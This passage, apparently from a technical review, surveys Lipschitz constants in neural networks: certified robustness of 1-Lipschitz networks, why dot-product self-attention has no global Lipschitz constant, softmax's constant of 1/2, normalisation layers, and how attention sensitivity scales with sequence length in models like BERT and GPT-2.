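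CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example. Prach and Lampert decomposed the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 strongest, about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. Ordinary networks can evidently use very faint patterns, which a small perturbation can erase. When they kept the 16 strongest components and all the faint ones but removed those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86%, while certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%.

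A lack of capacity doesn't explain the low certified accuracy. With training settings that favoured large margins, a 1-Lipschitz network certified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but it did much worse on test images.

Generated images help, though apparently less than real ones would. The generated CIFAR-10 set contains a million images, twenty times as many as the original training set. Adding it raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. The earlier trend would suggest a gain of about 20 points, not 6, for more than four doublings of the data. The trend must flatten as accuracy approaches 100%, and Prach and Lampert suspect that generated images are also of lower quality. The generated set also draws on outside information, since its makers filtered it with a model trained on 940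 million images.

### How much of the gap is due to the constraint?

On CIFAR-10, most of the gap in plain accuracy between 1-Lipschitz and ordinary networks comes from training for robustness. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two versions of the same loss. The first version did not depend on the scale of the scores, so widening the margins relative to the Lipschitz limit did not reduce the loss. The network trained this way reached 93.2% accuracy, close to the 94% of their ordinary network, but no test image had a certificate at 36/255. With the second version, which did depend on scale, accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified accuracy rose to 61.7%. The constraint and the architecture that enforces it therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and training for wide margins lowered it by another 16.

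Networks without a Lipschitz limit are also hard to make robust. Brau and colleagues cite a network adversarially trained with 300 million generated images that classified only 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. The researchers who trained it estimated that reaching the likely ceiling of about 90% would take around a billion times as much computation.

However, the constraint does reduce accuracy when the goal is robustness. The most robust of Chiron and colleagues' Lipschitz-limited networks classified 76.9% of test images correctly without an attack and 53.0% after AutoAttack, about 10 and 9 points less than their adversarially trained ResNet-18. Both networks were trained to be robust, so robustness alone cannot explain these differences. Part of the gap may arise because the Lipschitz limit, which makes robustness provable, has to hold for all inputs and not just near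 the data. The gap under attack may also be overstated, because a stronger attack could lower the ResNet's score. Better designs for Lipschitz-limited networks may close some of the gap.

For ImageNet, the available results give only a partial answer. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture for two target radii under the same Lipschitz limit. Its accuracy was 57.0% with a target of 0.141 and 41.0% with a target of 1, so training for robustness at the larger radius lowered accuracy by 16 points. They report no version trained for accuracy alone, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 57% and an ordinary ResNet-50's 76% is due to the Lipschitz constraint.

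## Is self-attention Lipschitz?

Standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it has one on any bounded set of inputs. This matters because the product bound needs a finite constant for every layer, and every block of a standard transformer contains a self-attention layer. The proof that no constant holds for all inputs is short, and many papers cite the result, but some misstate its cause or its consequences.

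### How attention computes its output

A self-attention layer receives a sequence of $N$ tokens. Each token is a vector of $D$ numbers that represents a piece of text or a patch of an image. The layer multiplies every token by three weight matrices, which gives the token a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To compute the output for token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token. Softmax turns these $N$ scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, the formulas are

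$$P=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(X)=P\,XW_V .$$

Softmax acts on each row separately, and $k$ is the dimension of a query vector. The matrix $P$ is the *attention map*, and its row $i$ holds the weights for token $i$. Transformers usually run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix.

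Suppose the tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token has scores of $1\times1=1$ and $1\times2=2$, which softmax turns into attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so its output is about 1.73. The second token has scores of 2 and 4, attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and an output of about 1.88.

*On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) defines attention as a function of separate queries, keys and values. In self-attention, all three come from the same tokens, so a change to one token changes its query, key and value at once.

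### Why the slope has no limit

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz in any $p$-norm, the family of norms that includes l2 and l-infinity. They show that one part of the Jacobian can be as large as one likes. The idea is easiest to see when each token is a single number. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $a\,x_ix_j$ for some number $a\neq0$, and the output for token $i$, leaving out the value weight, is $f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. Its derivative with respect to its own token is

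$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-f_i)^2\;+\;a\,x_iP_{ii}(x_i-f_i)\;+\;P_{ii}.$$

The three terms come from the token's roles as query, key and value, in that order. The value makes up a share $P_{ii}$ of the average. The key affects only the token's score with itself, while the query affects every score. When $x_i$ moves, the query changes the score of each token $j$ in proportion to $x_j$, so weight shifts between the low tokens and the high ones. This shift changes the average at a rate of $a$ times the variance of the tokens under the attention weights.

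When $x_i=0$, all of this token's scores are zero, so it gives every token the same weight, $1/N$, wherever the others are. The first term is then $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens, the middle term is zero, and the last is $1/N$. The variance has no upper limit because the other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

For tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$ with $a=1$, the variance is $2s^2/3$ and the derivative is

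$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3},$$

which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. At $s=100$, moving the middle token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. Moving it to 0.05 brings the output to 99.3, because almost all the weight is then on the token at 100. The choice of $p$-norm cannot prevent this. Only one input coordinate moves, so the input change has the same size in every $p$-norm, and the output change is at least as large as the change in this one coordinate.

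The same argument applies to tokens with many coordinates, with a covariance matrix replacing the variance. Adding a bias to the queries and keys does not generally make self-attention Lipschitz, because the query and its bias usually cancel for some token. The exceptions, where self-attention is Lipschitz, are degenerate cases, such as weights that make every score zero or heads that cancel each other exactly. Kim and colleagues also used gradient ascent to search for inputs that increase the Jacobian norm, and the norm kept growing.

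The proof is simpler with a token at zero, but tokens with two or more coordinates can produce the same effect without one. Suppose the tokens are $(1,0)$, $(0,s)$ and $(0,-s)$, with identity weight matrices and no scaling of the scores. The first token has scores of 1, 0 and 0, so its weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 for every $s$. If it moves slightly in the second coordinate, its output moves about $0.42s^2+0.58$ times as far, which is 43 times for $s=10$. The slope is large because the token divides its weight between tokens that are far apart.

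### Length, continuity and bounded inputs

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant at any fixed sequence length of two or more, because its slope grows without limit as the inputs get larger. With two tokens, 0 and $s$, and $a=1$, the derivative at the first token is $s^2/4+1/2$, or about 2,500 for $s=100$. Only input size causes this failure, though Luo and colleagues, in their review, attribute it to a Lipschitz bound that "grows with the sequence length and input norm itself". Sequence length can affect how large the constant is on bounded inputs.

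Their explanation also uses an upper bound to draw a conclusion about the true constant, but an upper bound can grow without limit even if the constant does not. For example, $1+R$ is a valid Lipschitz bound for tanh on inputs between $-R$ and $R$, but the true constant never exceeds 1. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by calculating the slope itself.

A continuous function can fail to be Lipschitz. Attention consists of products, exponentials and division by a positive sum, so, like the exponential function, it is smooth and has a finite slope at every input. Each output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them.

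Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. In the one-dimensional case, tokens between $-R$ and $R$ have a variance of at most $R^2$, which bounds the term that can grow without limit on unbounded inputs. Vuckovic and colleagues prove that attention is Lipschitz on closed and bounded sets. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives explicit bounds for token vectors of length at most $R$, including for masked attention, where each token can use only itself and earlier tokens.

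*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. Kim and colleagues warn that although this guarantees a Lipschitz constant exists, the constant may be too large to be useful. They add that bounding the inputs is harder in a network with several attention layers, because the range of inputs to each layer depends on the weights of earlier layers.

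Limiting the size of the inputs can make dot-product attention Lipschitz, although Brau and colleagues write that making attention Lipschitz "requires avoiding the bilinear product" of queries and keys. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a rescaled dot-product attention is 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values, in a suitable norm, if these have unit norm. LipsFormer, one of the remedies that Brau and colleagues list, uses cosine similarity, which is a dot product between vectors rescaled to length 1. Removing the dot product is also not always enough. Kim and colleagues prove that attention based on the distance between queries and keys is generally not Lipschitz unless both use the same weight matrix.

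The opposite mistake is to claim a global constant for ordinary attention. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) states that self-attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on all inputs if its three weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and the tokens and queries have the same length. The tokens 0, 10 and $-10$ with unit weights meet these conditions, but the slope there is 67. The proof bounds how fast softmax changes with the scores, but not how fast the scores change with the tokens. The paper cites Kim and colleagues for the full calculation.

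### Softmax has a constant of 1/2

Softmax itself is Lipschitz. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proves that its l2 constant of 1/2 holds in every $p$-norm and lists nine papers that assume an l2 constant of 1.

The proof starts from the Jacobian. If softmax returns the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the diagonal entries of its Jacobian are $w_i(1-w_i)$ and the others are $-w_iw_j$. The absolute values in row $i$ therefore add up to

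$$w_i(1-w_i)+w_i\sum_{j\ne i}w_j=2w_i(1-w_i)\le\frac12 .$$

The largest such sum is the operator norm of the Jacobian $J$ in l-infinity. In l1, which measures a change by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the operator norm is the largest column sum. The Jacobian is symmetric, so this is the same number. A standard inequality then covers the norms in between:

$$\|J\|_p\le\|J\|_1^{1/p}\,\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/p}\le\frac12 .$$

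The constant cannot be smaller than 1/2. Two equal scores give weights of 1/2 each. Raising one score by a tiny $\delta$ and lowering the other by $\delta$ raises one weight by almost exactly $\delta/2$ and lowers the other by the same amount, so the ratio of output change to input change approaches 1/2 in every $p$-norm as $\delta$ shrinks. The same example works for a longer list if all the other scores are very low. Nair calculated a ratio of about 0.49999995 with two scores of 0 and eight of $-20$.

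Trained models also come close to this limit of 1/2. Nair slightly changed the attention scores of several models and measured how much the attention weights changed. On questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the largest ratios of weight change to score change were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. No measurement exceeded 1/2. The measurements cover only the step from scores to weights, not the whole attention layer.

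The value of 1/2 holds only when the scores and the weights are measured in the same norm. In the example with two scores, the scores change by $\delta$ in l-infinity and the weights change by $\delta/2+\delta/2=\delta$ in l1, so the ratio is 1. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) proves that the ratio for this pair of norms is never larger than 1. If the scores change at rates $c_j$, weight $j$ changes at the rate $w_j(c_j-\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the weighted mean of the rates. The absolute values of these changes sum to the weighted average distance of the rates from their mean. That average is at most the standard deviation of the rates, which is at most 1 if no score changes at a rate above 1 in absolute value.

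With the l1 norm for the scores and the l-infinity norm for the weights, the constant is the largest absolute value of any Jacobian entry, which is at most 1/4. So 1/4, 1/2 and 1 are all correct for some choice of norms. Nair also cites a 2022 paper by Xu and others on certifiably robust transformers that gives 1/4. When the scores and weights use the same norm, 1/4 is too small, so a certificate that relied on it could be false. Using 1 instead of 1/2 would only make the certificate weaker.

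Softmax has a bounded Lipschitz constant, so the unbounded steepness of attention comes from the keys and values. In the example with tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, moving the middle token by a tiny $\delta$ changes its scores by about 0, $s\delta$ and $-s\delta$. Softmax turns these into smaller weight changes of 0, $s\delta/3$ and $-s\delta/3$. The layer then multiplies the weight changes by the values 0, $s$ and $-s$, which changes the output by $2s^2\delta/3$. One factor of $s$ comes from the keys and the other from the values, and neither has an upper limit.

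### Holding the keys fixed

A related mistake is to vary a token's query while holding its key, and often its value, fixed. With fixed keys and values, attention is a Lipschitz function of the query. In one dimension with $a=1$, its slope is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. For keys and values fixed at 0, 10 and $-10$, that variance is at most 100, however large the query is. But this function is not self-attention, where a token's query, key and value change together. Its Lipschitz constant also applies to only one set of keys and values, and no single constant works for all sets.

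Even on a given input, leaving out the keys can miss most of the slope. Suppose the tokens are $(100,0)$ and $(100,1)$, again with identity weight matrices and no scaling. The first token's query gives both tokens the same score, 10,000, and so the same weight. If only that query moves by a tiny $\delta$, the difference between the two scores changes by at most $\delta$, and the output by at most $\delta/4$. But if the second token moves by $\delta$ in its first coordinate, its key changes the score by $100\delta$, which changes the first token's output by about $25\delta$, a hundred times the most that moving the query can.

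Magarshak (2026), in *LAWS*, uses a Lipschitz constant for a whole transformer to certify that stored answers stay close to what the model would compute. The formula for attention accounts for changes in the values and the query but not in the keys, and it leaves out the length of the keys. For tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$ with unit weights, it gives $1+s/2$. At $s=10$ that is 6, but the true slope is 67. Magarshak notes that a precise bound needs another factor of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens, but here that raises the result only to about 10. The transformer in *LAWS* normalises its tokens before attention, which limits their size, so a finite constant may well exist, but this formula does not prove that it does.

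*Riemann GeoResolver* (2026) analyses how its attention layer responds to input changes, but it differentiates each output only with respect to its own query. It assumes bounded inputs, so a finite constant is plausible. However, the calculated constant could be too small for self-attention, because the keys and values also change with the input.

Holding the keys and values fixed is correct when the disturbance cannot reach their source. This can happen in cross-attention, where the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) first bounds the constant of cross-attention when both sequences change, then sets the two sequences equal to get self-attention. A change of l2 length $d$ in the tokens then occurs in both sequences, which makes a joint change of length $\sqrt2\,d$. The constant of self-attention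 is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times that of cross-attention on the same bounded set. The paper claims this only for sequences of fixed length with bounded tokens, which is consistent with the theorem.

### What the theorem means for robustness

The theorem rules out robustness certificates based on a global Lipschitz constant when the inputs to attention are unrestricted, because the certificate formula needs a finite $L$.

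The lack of a finite Lipschitz constant also rules out standard attention in designs that need a bounded constant for other reasons. For example, a residual block $x+f(x)$ is guaranteed to be invertible if $f$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Attention cannot meet this condition on unrestricted inputs, but the block might still be invertible, so Kim and colleagues tested this on sequences of 64 tokens, with one token at zero and the others random. They multiplied the attention output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 before adding it to the input. The usual procedure for inverting such blocks failed to recover the original tokens. They also suggest that training may become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are very large.

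The theorem does not show that transformers are easy to fool, because its proof uses freely chosen tokens and does not establish that a trained model ever receives such inputs. As with $\tanh(1000x)$, steepness far from the data need not affect any prediction. A steep attention layer makes a transformer fragile only if small changes to realistic inputs reach the steep region and change the layer's output enough to alter the prediction.

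A whole transformer may have a global Lipschitz constant even though attention alone does not. Many transformers apply a normalisation layer before attention, which rescales each token to a standard size. This bounds the tokens that reach attention, and attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs. The normalisation layer is Lipschitz too if it adds a small positive number before dividing, as standard implementations do. The two layers together therefore have a finite constant for all inputs, though it may be enormous. Kim and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer is unsuitable where one needs a Lipschitz network. Their conclusion fits the original 2017 design better, since that design normalises after attention and its first attention layer receives tokens that have not been rescaled.

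Robustness can still be certified without a global Lipschitz constant. Attention has a finite local constant around every input, which is why *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) studies local constants. Randomised smoothing also works with transformers, because it needs no Lipschitz constant for the network itself.

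## How sensitive is attention on the inputs it actually receives?

Most transformers rescale every token before attention receives it, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs. This constant depends on the weights, the size of the rescaled tokens and the length of the sequence. It describes the worst case, and attention can be far less sensitive on ordinary text.

### How normalisation limits the tokens

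LayerNorm, one of the two usual normalisation layers, handles each token separately. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's $D$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinates, $\odot$ is coordinatewise multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, often $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean or add a bias, and it divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

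With gains of 1 and no bias, neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm can return a vector longer than $\sqrt D$. This limit is 27.7 for the language model BERT, which has 768 coordinates per token. Castin, Ablin and Peyré conclude in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the tokens entering attention stay within a radius $R$ that depends only on the learned gains and biases. For RMSNorm, one can move the gains and the factor $\sqrt D$ into attention's weight matrices and treat every token as having length 1. This doesn't make attention any less sensitive, because the weight matrices grow to compensate.

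### The normalisation layer can be steep

Limiting the size of the tokens does not make the whole block well behaved, because a small change to a token can become a large one inside the normalisation layer. At a token with variance $\sigma^2$, LayerNorm stretches a small change by at most

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}},$$

as *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves. With gains of 1, this is about 1 for a variance of 1 and 0.1 for a variance of 100. At zero variance it is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and 1,000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

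For example, LayerNorm turns the two-coordinate token $(5,5)$ into $(0,0)$. Changing the token to $(5.001,4.999)$ changes the output to about $(0.30,-0.30)$, which is 300 times the change in the input. Without $\varepsilon$, any change in this direction, however small, would move the output to $(1,-1)$. LayerNorm with $\varepsilon=0$ therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, as *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out. RMSNorm has the same problem at a token of length zero. Proofs that leave out $\varepsilon$ need an additional assumption. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) first assumes that inputs to the normalisation layers stay away from zero, then shows that a positive $\varepsilon$ makes this assumption unnecessary.

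Published Lipschitz constants for normalization layers differ widely. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, gives $g/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for both RMSNorm and LayerNorm with gain $g$. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a constant that is $\sqrt D$ times as large for width $D$, or 27.7 times for BERT. The two results are consistent, because the second paper adds $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the squared coordinates rather than to their average. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence* has a factor of $D$ instead of $\sqrt D$, and Kim and colleagues describe their own bound for LayerNorm as loose.

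LayerNorm's steepness can carry through to the output of attention. Suppose the coordinates within each token are all equal, so LayerNorm maps every token to the zero vector. Attention then weights these vectors equally and returns their average. If the value matrix is the identity and every token shifts by the same tiny vector, chosen to leave each token's mean unchanged, every output moves 316 times as far. With this value matrix, the Lipschitz constant of the two layers together is therefore at least 316, even when the input is a single token.

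Tokens in a trained model are rarely this close to zero variance. In the more usual case, described in *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), RMSNorm removes the part of a disturbance that points along the token and divides the rest by the token's root mean square. If earlier layers have made a token large, normalisation shrinks the disturbance before it reaches attention. The figure of 316 matters mainly for guarantees that must hold for all inputs. Pethick avoids it by choosing $\varepsilon=g^2$, which gives RMSNorm a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. But the layer then no longer brings tokens to a standard size. With $g=1$, a token with a root mean square of 1 is scaled to 0.71, while one with a root mean square of 0.1 stays at about 0.1.

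### How the constant grows with sequence length

For $N$ tokens of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that the l2 Lipschitz constant of a single attention head satisfies

$$L\;\le\;\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4N+1)+N},\qquad A=\frac{W_QW_K^\top}{\sqrt k}.$$

The matrix $A$ combines the query and key weights, so the score between tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $x_i^\top Ax_j$. The matrix norms are spectral norms, and the size of a change is the $\ell_2$ length of the changes in all tokens taken together. If $\|W_V\|$, $\|A\|$ and $R$ all equal 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. For long sequences, the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$.

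This was a large improvement on some earlier bounds. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, by Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, quotes one from a 2024 method for training vision transformers that gives about 2 million for the same 100 tokens. The paper's own bound, $\|W_V\|\sqrt N\,(1+2R^2\|A\|)$, improves on Castin and colleagues' theorem and gives 30 and 300 in the two examples. Castin and colleagues' proof supports a smaller bound than their theorem states. Its last step has $N+1$ where the theorem has $4N+1$, which would lower the theorem's two values to about 25 and 245. Their theorem for masked attention already has $N+1$.

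The square root appears because many tokens can attend to the same one. Suppose tokens are single numbers, the score between two tokens is their product, and the value weight is 1. Suppose also that one token is at 10 and a hundred others are at 5. Each of the hundred has a score of 50 with the token at 10 and 25 with each token at 5, so it gives practically all its weight to the token at 10. If that token moves by a tiny $\delta$, all 101 outputs move by almost exactly $\delta$. The total change in the output has length $\sqrt{101}\,\delta$, about ten times the change in the input.

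Castin and colleagues use arrangements like this to prove a lower bound. When the value matrix is the identity,

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-2R^2\gamma}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the real eigenvalues of $A$. It is either the size of the most negative one or an eighth of the largest, whichever is greater. As long as $N$ is at most $1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the constant is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{N-1}$. For BERT and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found $R^2\gamma$ to be of the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, the condition holds for up to $10^{86}$ tokens.

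The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $N$, but they differ in size. For a head with $R^2\gamma=100$, an identity value matrix and 100 tokens, the lower bound is about 10. The upper bound is at least 3,500, because $\|A\|$ cannot be smaller than $\gamma$. The upper bound is therefore tight in its dependence on $N$, but the true constant may be far below 3,500.

### When length stops mattering

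The $\sqrt N$ growth cannot continue indefinitely if the scores are bounded. When every score lies between $-1$ and 1, no token can receive more than $e^2/N$ of another token's attention. With 10,000 tokens, this limit is 0.074%, so no single token can change all the outputs by much.

Castin and colleagues analyse this case by treating a very long sequence as a distribution of tokens, which they call the mean-field regime. The resulting bound does not contain $N$ at all:

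$$L\;\le\;\|W_V\|\,\big(1+3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With all norms and $R$ equal to 1, this bound is about 29.6 for every sequence length, while the first bound is 39 at 100 tokens and 387 at 10,000. The first bound's growth in this example does not reflect growth in the Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds about 29.6.

For trained models, the bound with $\sqrt N$ is tighter. If $\|A\|R^2$ is 100, the length-free bound contains a factor of $e^{200}$, which makes it useless. Castin and colleagues construct sequences on which attention's slope grows exponentially with $R^2$, so the exponential is not just an artefact of the proof. In these sequences, one token is far from a huge cluster of all the others. But they need about $e^{2\gamma R^2}$ tokens, far more than any text contains.

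A long sequence can also have a small slope. If the value matrix is the identity and all tokens are identical, each output is the plain average of the tokens, and small changes in the attention weights have no effect because every value is the same. Moving all tokens by the same $\delta$ moves every output by $\delta$, and no other change of the same overall size moves the outputs more. The slope at such an input is therefore exactly 1 for any number of tokens.

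Very large tokens don't necessarily make the slope steep either. Castin and colleagues fix the directions and relative lengths of the tokens and scale them all up. For almost every arrangement, each token's attention weight eventually falls almost entirely on a single token, and the slope is then at most about $\|W_V\|\sqrt N$, however large $R$ becomes. The exceptions are arrangements with exact ties between scores, such as the tokens 0, 100 and $-100$ from the proof that attention is not Lipschitz, where the middle token's output has a slope of 6,667. Moving that token from 0 to 0.05 reduces the slope to 68, and moving it to 0.2 reduces the slope to below 0.0001. The steep region becomes narrower as the tokens grow, but it still exists.

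### Measurements on language models

To measure attention's sensitivity on real text, Castin and colleagues fed BERT and GPT-2 passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles, using ten passages at each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They recorded the vectors that reached a chosen attention layer and estimated the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian at those inputs. They used power iteration, which avoids storing the full Jacobian, a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix for 100 tokens.

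On real text, the slope grew roughly like $N^{1/4}$ in BERT, with and without masking, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. At that rate, making a passage 16 times as long would double the slope, while the worst-case rate of $N^{1/2}$ would quadruple it. Castin and colleagues also built inputs like the one with a single dominant token, and on these the slope grew like $N^{1/2}$. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as large as real ones, with a radius of 15.5 or 21.5. For the random GPT-2, they had to use a radius of 100, compared with 27.7 for real text, because smaller tokens gave slower growth.

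The trained GPT-2's slope, however, could grow faster than $N^{1/2}$ on real text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed radius, because tokens in longer passages were larger on average in this model, even after LayerNorm. Castin and colleagues trace this effect to the way GPT-2 encodes each token's position.

These early results came from models from 2018 and 2019 and passages of at most 100 tokens. Jaca and colleagues have since measured a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The norm of the attention Jacobian was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly like $\sqrt N$, not $N^{1/4}$. They found the same qualitative pattern in Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The $N^{1/4}$ rate therefore doesn't hold for real text in general, and extrapolating either rate to the much longer inputs that current models accept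 would be risky.

Jaca and colleagues also followed small disturbances of the input vectors through all the model's layers. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, the final size was almost exactly proportional to the initial size, so the slope predicts the effect well for disturbances this small.

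A disturbance can grow inside the model without changing the text it writes. In about 90% of the pairs of runs Jaca and colleagues compared, the disturbed and undisturbed models began by producing identical words. At some point the disturbance changed which word ranked highest, and the two texts then diverged rapidly. Attention carried the disturbance forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. They also stayed identical at some intermediate attention spans, because the model had written enough words to move the disturbed prompt outside the attention span before any word changed.

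### Peaked attention is not the most sensitive kind

When one token already has nearly all the attention weight, a small change in the scores hardly alters the weights. Yet a common belief is that attention becomes unstable when it concentrates on one token. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models of single-cell biology, lists this concentration as one of two causes of instability in softmax attention. It measures concentration by the overall size of the attention weights, which reaches its maximum of 1 per row when one token receives all the weight. That size does not measure how fast the weights change as the scores change.

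If a row of the attention map is $p$, the Jacobian of softmax is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Its l2 norm is largest, at 1/2, when two tokens share the weight equally. The table compares this case with a peaked row and with a row that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens. The last column gives the norm when scores are measured in l-infinity and weights in l1.

| Attention weights | Softmax Jacobian, l2 norm | Softmax Jacobian, l-infinity to l1 |
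|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0396 |
| 0.01 for each of 100 tokens | 0.01 | 1 |

The peaked row is 25 times less sensitive than the evenly split one in both columns. *MSign* (2026), a paper on preventing instability in training, also notes that the derivative is small when attention is sharply peaked, and uses 1 minus the largest weight as a bound on the derivative's l2 norm. For the peaked row in the table, this bound is 0.01, about half the true norm, so a valid bound needs an extra factor of 2.

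Whether uniform attention is sensitive depends on the norm. Suppose a row gives equal weight to 100 tokens, and 50 of the scores rise by a tiny $\delta$ while the other 50 fall by $\delta$. Each weight then changes by $0.01\delta$. In l2, the scores change by $10\delta$ and the weights by $0.1\delta$, a ratio of 0.01. If we instead measure the scores by their largest change and the weights by the sum of their absolute changes, both equal $\delta$, and the ratio is 1. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses this second pair of norms and shows that sensitivity depends on how evenly a row's weight can be split between two groups of tokens. Uniform rows come close to the maximum, and so do many uneven ones. Sensitivity becomes small only when a row is strongly peaked.

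The l2 Lipschitz constant of softmax never exceeds 1/2. *Better Models, Faster Training* also states that the local Lipschitz constant of softmax grows exponentially with the largest score, but the result it cites is only an upper bound that contains an exponential.

A layer can be steep even when its attention is peaked, for two reasons. First, the keys and values multiply the sensitivity of softmax. With tokens 0.05, 100 and $-100$, the first token gives 99.3% of its weight to the token at 100, yet its output has a slope of 68. Second, many tokens may attend to the same one. This happens in the example with the token at 10, where the slope is about 10 even though softmax contributes almost nothing.

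### A bound that uses the attention map

The bounds in terms of $N$ and $R$ are the same for every text of a given length. Yudin and colleagues derived one that depends on the attention map $P$ at a particular input:

$$\|J\|\;\le\;\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(P_i)-P_i^\top P_i\big\|\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the attention head, $X$ is the matrix of all tokens, and $P_i$ is row $i$ of the attention map. The first term accounts for the change in the values with the attention weights held fixed. The second accounts for the change in the weights and depends on the most sensitive row.

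Identical tokens illustrate the advantage of this bound over one that depends only on length. If all tokens have length 1 and the weight norms are 1, then $\|X\|^2=N$, the attention map is uniform with $\|P\|=1$, and the softmax Jacobian has norm $1/N$, so the bound is $1+2=3$ for any sequence length. The true slope with an identity value matrix is 1. The length-only bound gives 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000.

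The first term depends on where peaked attention is directed. $\|P\|$ is 1 if every token attends only to itself, but $\sqrt N$ if they all attend only to the same token, which is 10 for 100 tokens. Transformers often direct much of their attention to a few fixed tokens, called attention sinks. Yudin and colleagues suggest that concentrated attention has a stabilising effect, but they call this a partial explanation and distinguish it from the usual meaning of a sink. For a true sink, the second term may shrink while the first grows.

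In the worst case, the new bound is looser than the older one. Since $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $NR^2$, the second term can grow in proportion to $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. With all norms and $R$ equal to 1, a single evenly split row could raise the bound to as much as 110 for 100 tokens and 10,100 for 10,000, even if all the other rows are uniform or sharply peaked.

Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on ViT-L, a large vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. They report that it was considerably tighter than the earlier bounds, based on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and all heads and layers. To calculate the softmax part quickly, they use only the two largest weights in each row, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

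$$\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big\|\;\le\;p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big).$$

This formula is exact for all three rows in the table. On ViT-L, it overestimated the softmax norm by 3.5% on average. The formula $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$, which comes from Nair's proof that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, was too high by 85%. The largest weight is also a valid bound, but it was about 21 times too large on average. The 3.5% figure applies only to softmax. The bound for the whole layer multiplies the norms of several matrices, which can make it much looser, just as multiplying layer norms does for a whole network.

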